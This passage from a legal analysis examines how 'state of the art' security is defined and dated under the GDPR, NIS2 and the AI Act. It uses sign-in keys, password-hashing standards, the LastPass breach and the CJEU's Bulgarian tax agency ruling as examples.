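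The definition is hard to apply, however. It counts research alongside technology and does not mention availability, which puts it somewhere between the German middle and highest levels. And if "appropriate" can include methods beyond the state of the art, then some methods can be more advanced than those at the "forefront". The sensible reading is that the forefront covers advanced methods already supported by good evidence, and that the more innovative methods are ones a provider develops itself. The chapter allows for these by treating a provider as advancing the state of the art if it shows that its own alternative is at least as safe or secure and more efficient.

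### One measure under four definitions

Phishing-resistant sign-in keys show how much the choice of definition matters. Such a key is a small device, or a chip in a phone or laptop, that holds a secret and uses it only for the web address where its owner registered the key. If a criminal lures a doctor to a fake login page, he can pass on any code she types to the real site, but nothing her key gives the fake page would work on the real one.

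Security keys can be assessed as of 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, and again as of December 2026. By the first date, they had been on sale for several years under an open industry standard from 2014. Google had required its staff to use them since early 2017, and in July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the requirement began. Most other organisations used one-time codes or only a password.

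By 2026, phones and laptops commonly had phishing-resistant authentication built in. NIST's 2025 guidelines require services that need two authentication factors to offer at least one phishing-resistant option.

The emissions directive does not cover logins, and the Code of Practice did not exist in 2018, so this comparison is partly hypothetical.

| Definition | Were the keys state of the art in May 2018? | Are they in December 2026? |
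|---|---|---|
| German middle level | Yes: on sale, tested, and better than codes | Yes: still the best widely sold option |
| ISO 14971 | No: accepted good practice was a code at most | Yes for administrators, arguable for ordinary staff |
| Best available techniques | Doubtful: cheap to buy, but much business software could not use them | Yes for most sectors |
| Code of Practice glossary | Yes: ahead of what others accepted | Probably not: they are likely to be best practice by now |

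In 2018, a company that used login codes would have met the ISO definition but not the German one. Whether the company had breached its duty would still have depended on risk and cost.

By 2026 the ISO and Code of Practice answers have both reversed. The Code's answer depends on the leading AI developers now accepting the keys as the best method, which seems likely. If they do, a developer could not cite its keys as proof that it works at the state of the art. A German auditor could still rate the keys as state of the art, because the German test compares a measure with whatever else is on the market, while the Code compares it with what the other developers already accept.

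This means that if every developer adopted the best known method, nothing would be beyond best practice, and no method would count as state of the art until someone invented a better one. The Code avoids an absurd result only because its definition of "appropriate" allows best practice to suffice.

The ISO answer for 2026 is uncertain because not all regulators require more than an ordinary code from a phone. Such a code can still satisfy the CNIL's 2025 guidance on large databases, so an inspector in Paris might regard codes as accepted good practice for most staff and expect security keys only for those with wide powers over the system.

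### A tool that one firm built and does not sell

All four definitions become harder to apply when a company builds a security tool for its own use and doesn't share or sell it. For example, if an AI developer writes software that detects unusual copying of large files far better than any commercial product, it may be unclear whether a rival has to match it.

The tool fairly clearly falls outside the emissions directive's definition, because the rival has no reasonable access to it and nobody has developed it on a scale that the sector could use. ISO 14971 also excludes it, because one firm's private practice is not generally accepted. TeleTrusT's definition is based on what the market offers, so it excludes the tool as well.

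Schmitz discusses a case in which a single vendor sells a proprietary tool to its competitors only on abusive terms. She suggests that such a tool is arguably not "available" in the strict sense. The argument is stronger when no one sells the tool at all.

A provider cannot adopt a tool it has never heard of, so a duty to match secret tools would be impossible to follow. That is a reason to exclude such tools, although the Code's glossary could be read to include them because they might belong to the forefront of technology.

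A tool that is not for sale can raise the standard once its method is public and others have shown that they can reproduce it. Google began publishing papers in 2014 on BeyondCorp, its internal system for checking the user and the device at every request instead of trusting everyone inside the office network. It did not sell a product based on the system until 2020. In the years between, a large technology company could have built something similar from the papers, but a district hospital could not. For organisations without the engineers to build their own, it is better to wait for a product before raising the standard, or to treat the difficulty as a matter of cost.

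If the firm that built the tool leaves it switched off and suffers a theft, it can hardly argue that the tool was unavailable. Even if the tool is not part of the general state of the art, the firm had a working protection and must explain why security without it was appropriate to the risk. The drawback is that a firm that invents better security is then judged more strictly than competitors that don't. That is tolerable as long as the extra duty covers only tools that work and cost little to use. If it also covered unfinished experiments, firms would have a reason not to start them.

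### Carrying a definition into another statute

The usual mistake is to take a clear definition from one law and apply it under another, which is easy to do because the laws often use identical words.

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read scans. Medical device law applies to the software's manufacturer, and the AI Act will too once its high-risk duties begin. The hospital is responsible for its patients' data under the GDPR. If its lawyers defend an old login system by quoting the ISO note that the most advanced solution is not necessary, they are relying on a definition written for the safety of devices. A regulator who quoted the Code of Practice to demand stronger security from the hospital would also be misapplying a definition, since the glossary defines its terms only for that chapter of the Code.

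Borrowing from emissions law causes a less obvious problem, because it lets an organisation use the same cost to lower its duty twice. Suppose a chain of clinics argues that sign-in keys are not "available" because the sector cannot afford them. If the argument succeeds, the state of the art no longer includes the keys and falls to login codes. The clinics can then argue under Article 32 that cost justifies security weaker than login codes.

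Bavaria's chamber of architects, the Bayerische Architektenkammer, quotes the definition of "Stand der Technik" in DIN 820-2, the German standard on how to write standards. That definition is almost word for word the ISO definition, so even within Germany, an engineer and a judge can use the same phrase for different levels. The same confusion can arise in contracts. A hospital that requires "state of the art" security from a software supplier should write down which definition it means, because the supplier may have ISO 14971 in mind.

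## Establishing the state of the art on a given date

A security measure can be state of the art one year and obsolete ten years later, so an assessor has to fix a date before comparing technologies. For a single database, the assessor has at least three options: the day the organisation chose the system, the years it ran the system, and the day an attacker got in.

### Which date counts

All three dates can matter under the GDPR. Article 25 names the first two, and the main guidance on them is *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how those authorities are likely to apply the article.

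The design date applies to purchases of software, hardware and services, so a hospital that chose a records system in March 2020 had to consider what the market offered that month.

The duty continues once the system is running. The EDPB calls the state of the art "a dynamic concept that cannot be statically defined at a fixed point in time". A measure that once gave adequate protection may stop doing so, and a controller that fails to keep up can breach Article 25 without having changed anything. This applies even to systems older than the GDPR, so a hospital can't defend a login system from 2012 by showing that it was excellent at the time. The duty also covers organisational measures, such as staff training, and work that the controller has handed to processors.

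Article 32 applies for as long as the organisation processes the data, so the same approach makes sense even though the article does not mention two dates. Article 15 of the AI Act likewise requires high-risk systems to keep an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

Neither GDPR article mentions the date of a breach. That date matters mainly when someone claims compensation, because the claim concerns the harm from a particular theft. If a thief copied a hospital's patient files in June 2024, the relevant protection is what the hospital had in place that month. Protections it installed in July do not help its defence, and a weakness that researchers first discovered in August should not count against it.

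A regulator does not need a breach to act, so it can examine any period in which the duty applied. The French health website had stopped using plain HTTP in October 2019, but the CNIL still examined the earlier period in its 2023 decision.

It is less clear how quickly a controller must react when the state of the art changes. The EDPB asks for regular reviews but gives no interval. A reasonable period presumably depends on how dangerous the weakness is and how hard it is to fix. An organisation can often install an urgent patch within days, while replacing a hospital's records system may take more than a year and require temporary protections. Under the CNIL's guidance on multifactor authentication, for example, controllers had at least eight months before the first inspections.

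### Documents that give the phrase content

Lawyers and experts usually establish the state of the art from documents, which differ a lot in authority. For NIS2, the European Commission has issued binding requirements for some digital businesses, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has explained them in guidance. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, publishes technical guidelines and a catalogue of measures called Grundschutz. TeleTrusT publishes the industry guideline that builds on the Kalkar levels. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

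| Document | Author | Legal force | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 | European Commission | Binding on the businesses it covers | When the Commission amends it |
| NIS2 technical guidance (June 2025) | ENISA | None | No fixed cycle |
| Technical guidelines | BSI | Mostly recommendations, unless a law or contract makes them binding | Varies; roughly yearly for cryptography |
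| Grundschutz and its successor, Grundschutz++ | BSI | Voluntary for most companies | Moving from PDF editions to an online library |
| State of the art guideline | TeleTrusT | None | Planned every two years, with small revisions between |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, but contracts often require it | Editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022 |
| AI Act cybersecurity standard (draft prEN 18282) | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of compliance once cited in the EU's Official Journal | Unfinished when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 |

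The EDPB accepts that standards and similar texts can indicate the state of the art, but the controller must still check that a measure suits its own processing.

If a measure appears in a 2023 edition of one of these documents, that is good evidence that experts knew of it by 2023. Its absence is much weaker evidence that they did not, because with a two-year cycle, a product that went on sale just after one edition may not be included until the next, almost two years later.

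### Binding rules for digital services

The Commission's regulation, adopted in October 2024, covers cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital business. Its Annex contains the requirements, and the European Union's *Article 2 Technical and methodological requirements* (2024) explains how to apply them. As under NIS2 itself, the level of security must be appropriate to the company's risks. Some requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A company that decides not to follow one of these must document its reasons understandably.

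Such a record is useful evidence. If a cloud provider wrote down in May 2025 why it could not yet use a certain login method, a regulator in 2027 can check that explanation against the products available in May 2025, and the provider cannot later invent a better reason.

The Annex is more specific than NIS2 itself, but it still uses the open-ended phrase "state of the art". For logins, it requires companies to use state-of-the-art authentication methods to the extent feasible. ENISA's guidance helps by giving advice on each requirement, examples of evidence and references to matching standards. A company may choose another method, but an auditor who works from the guidance will probably ask why.

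### German guidelines and the new library

BSI guidelines sometimes state the date to which they are current. *Beschaffungsleitfaden* (Landeck, Seak and colleagues, 2014), a guide to buying telephone systems, states that it reflects the state of the art up to August 2014. An expert could use it to reconstruct what a careful buyer knew that summer, but it would be poor evidence of the state of the art in 2016.

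Guidance can also give notice of a future change. In November 2026, the manage it article *Quantensicher ab 2030* reported on a new BSI guideline on security against quantum computers from 2030. A company that buys a system now and expects it to last ten years will find it hard to argue in 2031 that the issue came as a surprise.

The BSI is also replacing its Grundschutz catalogue with a machine-readable version, Grundschutz++. According to the software vendor Orbiq, the BSI published a preview on GitHub on 29 September 2025 under the name "Stand-der-Technik-Bibliothek" (state of the art library). Germany's NIS2 legislation set 1 January 2026 as the date for the change, as Reinhardt (2026) notes in slides for the consultancy HiSolutions.

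The new system was not ready to replace the old one on that date. heise online's *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++* reports that the first guide is only for pilot projects, and that the BSI has until the end of 2028 to develop the method, the auditing scheme and the other tools users need. In the presentation *Grundschutz++*, BSI official Oppelt scheduled the pilot phase for April to September 2026 and publication of the method for October. That plan lets organisations obtain certificates under the old scheme until October 2031.

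During the transition, the old catalogue is the safer reference for judging a working system. The new library's name does not give its contents legal force. But the library is on GitHub, which keeps a dated record of every change to a file, so an expert will be able to recover the exact text for any day. With PDF guidelines, an expert can do this only if someone kept the old edition.

### Management standards and the unfinished AI standard

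ISO/IEC 27001 describes how an organisation should manage security by assessing risks, choosing controls, checking that they work and improving them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex. One requires rules on the use of cryptography, but the standard does not specify which algorithm to use. *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from the TeleTrusT member firm CyberCompare, counts about 100 abstract requirements on 100 pages in the wider ISO 27000 series and about 1,100 concrete measures on 4,000 pages in the BSI's catalogue. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is therefore decent evidence that a hospital reviewed its security in a given year, but weak evidence that its password storage was current.

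There is less evidence of the state of the art for AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems who follow a harmonised standard would be presumed to meet Article 15, but only after the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal. Following the draft does not create this presumption.

Another standards body, ETSI, published EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI models and systems, in early 2026. An expert can cite it as evidence of what specialists recommended by then. It does not create the presumption, because "European standard" and "harmonised standard" are different legal categories.

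### How TeleTrusT scores a measure

The TeleTrusT guideline is unusual because it explains how it decides that something is state of the art. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) describe the method in that year's English edition, and the 2025 edition still rates measures on the same two scales, according to CyberCompare. It works as follows:

1. An author describes a measure, such as multifactor authentication, in a standard template.
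2. The template contains simple questions about how far experts recognise the measure and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, which correspond to the three German levels, and every answer needs a reason.
3. The answers earn points, and averaging them gives one score for recognition and one for practice.
4. The two scores place the measure on a chart. Measures that have not reached the market are on the left and belong to the state of science. Established, standardised measures are at the top right and belong to the generally accepted rules. The state of the art lies between them, and measures that experts no longer recognise are at the bottom.
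5. Security experts evaluate the entry anonymously on an online platform.
6. A panel discusses the results and either accepts the entry or rejects it with reasons, in which case the author can revise it and try again.

Suppose the three answers were worth one, two and three points. A login tool that has been on sale for a year might average 2.5 for recognition and 1.7 for practice, which would put it in the middle of the chart. If its practice score rose to 2.9 over the next five years and its recognition score stayed the same, it would move towards the generally accepted rules.

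TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the best performance on the market, but the two scores in its method measure reputation and experience. Bartels and colleagues assume that each security measure suits its purpose and do not test this for individual cases. A good position on the chart therefore does not prove that a measure stops more attacks than the alternatives. The guideline also leaves out cost, because that depends on the organisation.

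The guideline nevertheless has some standing outside Germany. TeleTrusT's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* announced that ENISA had worked with TeleTrusT on the English edition. The EDPB cites the guideline in a footnote, and suggests in another that the Kalkar decision could be the basis for an objective definition of "state of the art". Clyde & Co expect authorities and courts to rely on the 2025 edition when they apply Article 32. TeleTrusT describes the guideline as a starting point that cannot replace an assessment of the individual case.

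Old editions can be more useful than the current one. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018) already listed two-factor authentication among the advanced methods that organisations should always consider. The company in the example that relied on a twelve-character password in 2018 could not have said that nothing better was known, because German experts were publicly recommending something stronger. Its login could still have been lawful, since risk and cost also count.

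### Who writes the guidance

Many contributors to the TeleTrusT guideline work for security vendors. TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* lists contributors from companies including CrowdStrike, G DATA, genua and secunet. CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection and response, software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Two of its employees contributed to the 2023 edition, which has a chapter on that kind of software.

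The authors' employers gain when more measures count as state of the art, though none of this proves that the chapter is wrong. CyberCompare finds that some recommendations in the 2025 edition, such as monitoring the dark web for stolen data, go far beyond what cyber insurers usually require. The newsletter also recommends using the guideline to argue for a larger security budget.

However, the people who understand these products mostly work for firms that make, sell or install them. The BSI depends on such people too. Its 2014 guide to telephone systems names two BSI officials and seven people from a consultancy. TeleTrusT also has some safeguards. Experts evaluate entries anonymously, the guideline describes types of measure instead of products, the contributors' names are public, and each operator must judge for itself what is proportionate.

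These safeguards make it harder to favour one vendor over another, but they do less to counter the interest all vendors share in selling more kinds of security.

Standards written by the organisations that have to follow them may instead require too little, a risk Schmitz raises about industry associations. German law let operators of critical infrastructure propose security standards for their own sector, and the BSI approved the first one, for water and sewage, in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues complain that it is unclear how the sector chose its requirements or what criteria the BSI used to approve them.

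A court can allow for bias in both vendors' guidelines and a sector's own standards. A vendors' guideline is good evidence that a measure was on sale and that experts knew about it, but weaker evidence that a particular clinic needed it. A sector's own standard is strong evidence against a utility that lacks a protection the standard requires.

### Password storage from MD5 to 600,000 iterations

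Password storage is a good test case for establishing the state of the art on a given date, because the recommendations contain numbers. A careful website runs each password through a hash function, which turns it into a string of characters that nobody can simply turn back into the password, and stores only that string. A thief who steals the list has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches.

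Salting and iteration make this harder. A salt is a random value that the website adds to each password before hashing, so that two users with the same password get different hashes and the thief has to attack each account separately. Iteration means repeating the calculation thousands of times, which causes a delay that the user hardly notices at login but that slows down every guess the thief makes.

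MD5, published in 1992, is very fast, which is a drawback for storing passwords. Unix systems had used salts since the 1970s, but many websites later stored unsalted MD5 hashes. In 2000 the specification for PBKDF2, a method that combines a salt with repeated hashing, recommended at least 1,000 iterations. NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, later made recommendations too.

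The last column below estimates how long one graphics card would need to try every possible eight-character password for one account. There are 95 possible characters for each position, which gives about 6.6 quadrillion combinations. The speeds come from a 2022 benchmark of an Nvidia RTX 4090, in which the card tested about 164 billion MD5 guesses a second. All the PBKDF2 rows use the SHA-256 hash function.

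| Year | Method or recommendation | Iterations | Time to try every password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | MD5 | 1 | 11 hours |
| 2000 | PBKDF2 specification | at least 1,000 | 24 years |
| 2017 | NIST | at least 10,000 | 240 years |
| 2021 | OWASP | 310,000 | 7,400 years |
| 2023 | OWASP | 600,000 | 14,200 years |

The long times are misleading, since thieves rent many cards and most people do not choose random passwords. The same card could try a billion common passwords in less than a hundredth of a second against MD5, about two minutes against 1,000 iterations and 19 hours against 600,000. Good storage gives users time to change their passwords, but it can't protect a password as common as "football1".

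The official iteration counts rose more slowly than computing power. On the rough assumption that computers double in speed every two years, 1,000 iterations in 2000 correspond to about 360,000 in 2017, but NIST's minimum that year was 10,000. In its 2025 guidelines, NIST replaced the fixed rule with an open standard. It no longer gives a number and instead advises organisations to make the calculation as computationally demanding as is practical, and more so over time.

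The legal response came even later. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash. The attack destroyed confidence in MD5, although it did not reveal stored passwords, for which the function's speed was the greater danger. The CNIL considers that MD5 stopped being state of the art that year. Its recommendation to store passwords with a strong, salted function followed thirteen years later, in January 2017, and it sanctioned the health website six years after that, in May 2023.

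MD5 was still unacceptable during the delay. By the CNIL's dating, it had been out of date for 14 years when the GDPR began to apply in 2018, so the website could have breached Article 32 from that day.

Upgrading also takes less work than it sounds. A website cannot recover its users' passwords from the old hashes, but it can run those hashes through a slow hash function overnight, then create new hashes directly from the passwords as people log in. An organisation that still has plain MD5 hashes years later will struggle to cite technical difficulty as an excuse.

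### Judging an old system by new guidance

In the second half of 2022, for example, attackers copied backups of encrypted password vaults belonging to customers of the password manager LastPass. The strength of the encryption depended partly on how many PBKDF2 iterations LastPass applied to each master password, and its default was 100,100. OWASP raised its recommendation to 600,000 in early 2023, and LastPass soon adopted the same figure.

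A fair assessment of LastPass in 2022 should compare its default of about 100,000 iterations with the 310,000 that OWASP recommended when the attackers took the vaults, not with the later figure of 600,000. The default was well below even the earlier figure. The security researcher Wladimir Palant also reported that some older accounts were still set to 5,000 iterations or fewer, because LastPass had raised the default for new customers without moving all existing ones to it. The assessment therefore has to establish which settings were in use on the date, as well as which ones the company advertised.

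A later document can be good evidence of the state of the art on a given date if it describes what was known then. The CNIL's 2023 decision is a fair source for the status of MD5 in 2018 because it explains when experts abandoned the function.

### Relying on an overtaken standard

Conversely, a standard can remain in force after it has stopped describing the state of the art. NIST SP 800-132, a 2010 recommendation on turning passwords into encryption keys, set a minimum of 1,000 iterations and was still in force in 2022. A company that used 1,000 iterations that year could have cited a current NIST text, although NIST had recommended 10,000 in its own login guidelines since 2017 and OWASP had recommended 310,000 since 2021.

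This defence should fail under the GDPR. The EDPB says that controllers who rely on standards must still verify that their measures are effective. Bartels and colleagues add that evaluating measures once and then patching regularly is not enough, and that an organisation has to regularly compare its measures with the alternatives on the market. For password storage, that comparison might take an afternoon each year.

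A harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity would give providers more protection than SP 800-132 gave those who followed it, because it would carry a legal presumption of conformity, but that presumption can be rebutted. If researchers publish an attack that defeats a method in the standard, a provider that knows about the attack and changes nothing takes a considerable risk, even before the standard is revised.

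## Weighing the measure against risk and cost

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, a hospital may not have to buy a better login system even if one was on sale on the relevant date, because what it must do also depends on the risk to people and on the cost. The main authority on how to weigh these factors is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), it was the court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

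### The breach at the Bulgarian tax agency

On 15 July 2019 the media revealed that someone had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency (Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite) and published personal data from it on the internet. The breach affected more than six million people, in a country of about seven million, though some of the victims were foreigners.

Several hundred of them sued. One, whom the court calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. She feared that somebody would misuse her data in the future, or would blackmail, assault or kidnap her, but she did not claim that any misuse had already happened. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders.

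A court in Sofia dismissed her claim in November 2020. It found that hackers had caused the breach, that VB had not proved any failure in the agency's security, and that she had suffered no damage that called for compensation. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred five questions to the CJEU:

1. Does a breach by outsiders show by itself that the security measures were not appropriate?
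2. If not, how closely must a court examine the measures?
3. Who has to prove that they were appropriate, and is an expert's report both necessary and sufficient as proof?
4. Does an attack by outsiders free the controller from liability?
5. Can the fear of future misuse count as damage?

On the first question, the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inadequate. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", which the court read as a system for managing risk that does not claim to eliminate breaches. The court added that the GDPR expects controllers to be able to demonstrate their compliance. A controller could not do so after a successful attack if the attack alone proved non-compliance.

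A month later, the CJEU (2024) took the same approach in a case where a company's own staff had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person. It held that this mistake alone did not prove that the company's measures were inappropriate.

### The two-stage test

Paragraph 42 of the Bulgarian judgment divides the assessment into two stages:

1. Identify the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, including how likely and how severe each one is.
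2. Check whether the controller's measures fit those risks, in the light of the state of the art, what the measures cost, and what the controller does with the data, on what scale, in what setting and why.

For example, a fertility clinic's 20 doctors might open patient files from home with a password. In the first stage, the clinic notes that criminals often trick people into revealing passwords and that a thief could use these files for blackmail, so the harm is likely and severe. In the second stage, it considers giving each doctor a €50 sign-in key. The keys would cost €1,000 in total and take some hours to set up, which few clinics could call excessive given the risk.

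Cost is considered only in the second stage. If the keys cost €100,000, the clinic might have an argument for choosing another measure, but it could not rate the risk to its patients as lower because the keys were expensive.

The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but a national court must examine their substance and not only what the controller intended. The CJEU tells courts to look at what the measures are, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. A hospital that buys excellent monitoring software but assigns nobody to read the alerts would do badly on application and effect.

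Paragraph 30 of the judgment describes the duty as adopting measures meant to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible". Read literally, this is stricter than the test above because it leaves no room for cost, since a controller can nearly always spend more. But under the same paragraph, courts must apply the criteria in Article 32, which include cost. The phrase probably describes what the measures should aim at, and paragraph 42 is the safer guide to how much a controller has to do.

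### Who has to prove it

The Sofia court had dismissed the claim partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. The CJEU held that, in a claim for compensation, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges based this on the wording of Articles 5, 24 and 32. They also reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what went wrong inside a system they had never seen.

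A breach does not prove a failure, but after one the controller has to produce evidence that its security was appropriate. A controller with no records from the time will probably lose, even if its security was good.

The agency could not rely on an expert's report alone. The GDPR has no rules on how much weight such a report carries, so national law governs this, within limits set by the CJEU. National courts cannot treat a report as necessary in every case, because other evidence may be enough, such as a recent review by an independent authority. The review has to be recent because the GDPR requires controllers to update their measures when necessary. Courts also cannot treat a report as sufficient, because the person suing is entitled to a judge's own assessment.

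The CJEU held on the fourth question that an attack by outsiders does not in itself excuse the controller. The controller can still escape liability by proving that its failure did not cause the damage. Suppose a hospital has no multifactor authentication, but a thief gets its files by stealing a backup disk from a courier's van. The lack of multifactor authentication may be an infringement, but it did not cause this loss.

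The Advocate General, an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the court, would also have excused a controller that proved it had not been negligent. *One two three fault*, a Conflict of Laws blog post, criticises the judges for ignoring the question of fault. They addressed it a week later in a different case and, according to *Article 82 GDPR*, a note by the law firm Houthoff, concluded that liability depends on fault, but that courts presume fault unless the controller disproves it. A written comparison of measures, risks and costs from before the attack is therefore about the most useful document a controller can have.

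The last answer largely favored VB. Fear of misuse can be damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. The claimant must prove that she suffered such damage, and the national court must check that her fear is well founded in her circumstances. The fear is easier to believe if the thief published her tax number and home address online than if the police recovered the only copy unopened.

### A ceiling or a minimum

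Lawyers can understand the role of the state of the art in this weighing in two ways. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella took the view that it limits the required technology to what is reasonably possible when the controller implements it, according to *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023), a summary of his opinion by the British technology law society SCL. On this view, nobody can fault the Bulgarian agency for lacking a defence that came to market in 2021.

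On the other reading, the state of the art is a minimum with exceptions. The controller starts from the best proven measures on the market and needs a reason, which may be cost, to choose something weaker. Section 30 of Germany's BSI Act comes close to this reading for organisations covered by NIS2.

The two readings agree on most cases. Both leave out technology that does not exist yet, and both let a controller do less when the risk is small. They differ over what a controller has to explain. The sports club with 300 email addresses can pick login codes under the first reading because they suit the risk, but under the second it has to explain why it did not pick security keys.

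The GDPR's wording favours reading the state of the art as a ceiling, or at least does not support reading it as a minimum. Article 32 says "taking into account", and the second stage of the CJEU's test likewise lists the state of the art, alongside cost, as something to consider. The judges did not adopt the Advocate General's formula, but nothing in their test contradicts it. The burden of proof makes the two readings closer in practice, because a controller that has to prove its measures were appropriate will have to explain why it passed over a better one that it could have bought. Treating the state of the art as a minimum is therefore fairly good advice for a security officer, even though the legal text does not require it.

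The Advocate General's opinion refers to what is possible "at the time of implementation". Because the controller's duty continues for as long as the system runs, this can't mean that a system that was good enough when installed stays good enough. He also wants courts to balance the interests of the people affected against the controller's economic interests and "technological capacity". Capacity, like cost, is better treated as a possible reason for doing less, rather than as part of the state of the art itself.

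A harder case for the ceiling is a risk that stays high even with the best security available. A company might want to store the DNA profiles of a million people and conclude that a determined foreign intelligence service would break in no matter what security it bought. The ceiling means that nobody can demand better technology, but it does not necessarily allow the company to go ahead. Under recital 84 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot reduce a high risk with available technology at a reasonable cost should consult the supervisory authority before it starts, and the authority can ban the processing. The company could also choose to store fewer profiles or none.

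### The weighing as arithmetic

The CJEU did not say how much cost is too much. Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021) tried to quantify the balance in *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*. In their basic comparison, they multiply the probability of an incident in a given year by the harm it would cause, and compare the result with the annual cost of the protection. American lawyers know a similar comparison as the Hand formula, after the judge who used it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge.

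To assess the costs, they interviewed 27 organisations in health, retail and services, and education and research about measures for three tasks: keeping emails confidential, teaching staff the data protection rules and restricting physical access to data. They took the measures from guidance such as TeleTrusT's and sorted them by risk. For example, a low-risk organisation encrypts the connection that carries its emails, while a high-risk one also encrypts the content of the emails.

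They measured harm by what an organisation would pay in fines, compensation and legal costs. In a database of 85 fines that cited Article 32, the average fine for a large company was €9 million. Compensation and legal costs added about €3,300. They assumed a 25% chance each year that people's rights would be violated, which is in line with survey data on cyber incidents.

The first column below contains their figures for a company with 5,000 employees and high-risk data. The second doubles the probability and keeps everything else the same.

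| | 25% chance per year | 50% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one incident | €9 million | €9 million |
| Expected harm per year | €2.25 million | €4.5 million |
| Yearly cost of the measures | €2.58 million | €2.58 million |
| Difference | Measures cost €330,000 more | Measures save €1.92 million |

The company would lose money on the measures at 25% and gain at 50%. The measures and their prices are the same in both columns, so more frequent attacks are enough to make the measures financially worthwhile. This calculation doesn't settle whether the legal duty changes in the same way.

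The table assumes that the measures prevent every incident, which no measures do. It also leaves out the company's initial spending of €2.48 million. Spread over five years, that adds about €500,000 a year, so the measures pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of an incident is above roughly 34%.

The same method works better for deciding about one measure at a time, which is what a security officer usually has to do. Encrypting the content of emails would cost this company €232,000 at the start and €43,900 a year, or about €90,000 a year over five years. If encryption prevented one incident in forty, it would be worth its cost at a 50% chance of an incident, when it would save about €113,000 a year, but not at a 25% chance, when it would save about €56,000.

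Night reception staff at the company's five sites would cost €612,000 a year. To justify that, they would have to cut the yearly chance of an incident by almost seven percentage points. Email encryption would have to cut it by only one percentage point. A company that looked only at the total of €2.58 million might reject the cheaper email encryption along with the night staff.

For small organisations, the result depends heavily on which measures the list includes. A firm with ten employees and high-risk data would spend at least €78,400 a year to prevent an expected harm of €2,230. Doubling the probability raises the expected harm to €4,450, still far below the cost. But €73,800 of that cost pays for someone to register visitors during the day, which few ten-person firms need. Without that post, the cost falls to about €4,600, close to the expected harm at the doubled probability.

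### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission is harm to other people. Fines go to the state and compensation goes to those who sue, so neither measures the harm to everyone whose data was stolen. Selzer and colleagues found no compensation award for a breach of Article 32 alone, and the claimant got nothing in eight of the 13 GDPR compensation cases they studied.

In the Bulgarian case, the agency would have paid €255,000 if 500 people had each won the €510 that VB asked for, and more than €3 billion if all six million victims had. Neither figure is a good estimate of the real harm, because many victims may not have worried much and a few may have suffered far more than €510. But the difference between them shows that an organisation that counts only its likely legal costs can miss nearly all of the harm.

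Article 32 does not let a controller measure risk by the fines it expects, because the risk in the CJEU's first stage is the risk to people's rights and freedoms. Selzer and colleagues stress that the GDPR does not permit a purely economic weighing, and that cost may only influence which measures a controller selects and how. A clinic therefore can't defend poor protection of psychiatric files by showing that fines are rare. Selzer and colleagues roughly estimate that a large company should expect one fine every 1,200 years and a small company one every five million years, so hardly any company would need security if only expected fines counted.

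The harm figure also depends heavily on two very large fines from the UK regulator. Without them, the average falls from €9 million to €1.1 million. One was evidently the €204.6 million fine announced against British Airways in 2019, which the regulator cut to £20 million in October 2020, two months after the researchers had collected their data. With an average of €1.1 million, the expected harm at a 25% chance is about €275,000 a year. Even the doubled figure is far below the cost of the measures, so the doubling matters only if the two fines are included.

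Nobody has good data on how often breaches happen either. Two of the 27 organisations interviewed had each had at least 100 breaches that they would now have to report, which is more than the total number of fines in the database. Sixteen had never considered what a breach might cost them. The calculation also requires an estimate of how far a particular measure reduces the breach rate, which few organisations could give.

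Leaving out a measure's benefits beyond data protection makes it look too expensive, because its whole cost is then charged to data protection. Nine interviewees needed their security measures to win customers, and others valued the protection of their reputation or trade secrets. A remote access system that keeps intruders out also lets staff work from home.

An average is a particularly bad guide to rare disasters. A developer of AI models might estimate a 1% chance per year that someone steals its weights, and value its own loss at €500 million because competitors would gain what it spent on training. That justifies spending up to €5 million a year to prevent the theft. If the thief could also use the model to do €50 billion of damage to other people, including that damage raises the figure to €505 million. The developer has much less reason to estimate the damage to others than to estimate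 its own loss carefully.

The arithmetic is still useful despite these gaps. To do it, an organisation has to write down its assumptions, which a court can then examine. It can also expose a weak excuse based on cost. If a measure costs less than even the organisation's own expected loss, leaving it out is very hard to defend, because that figure excludes all the harm to other people. A result against the measure is much weaker evidence that leaving it out was justified.

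### How much risk may remain under the AI Act

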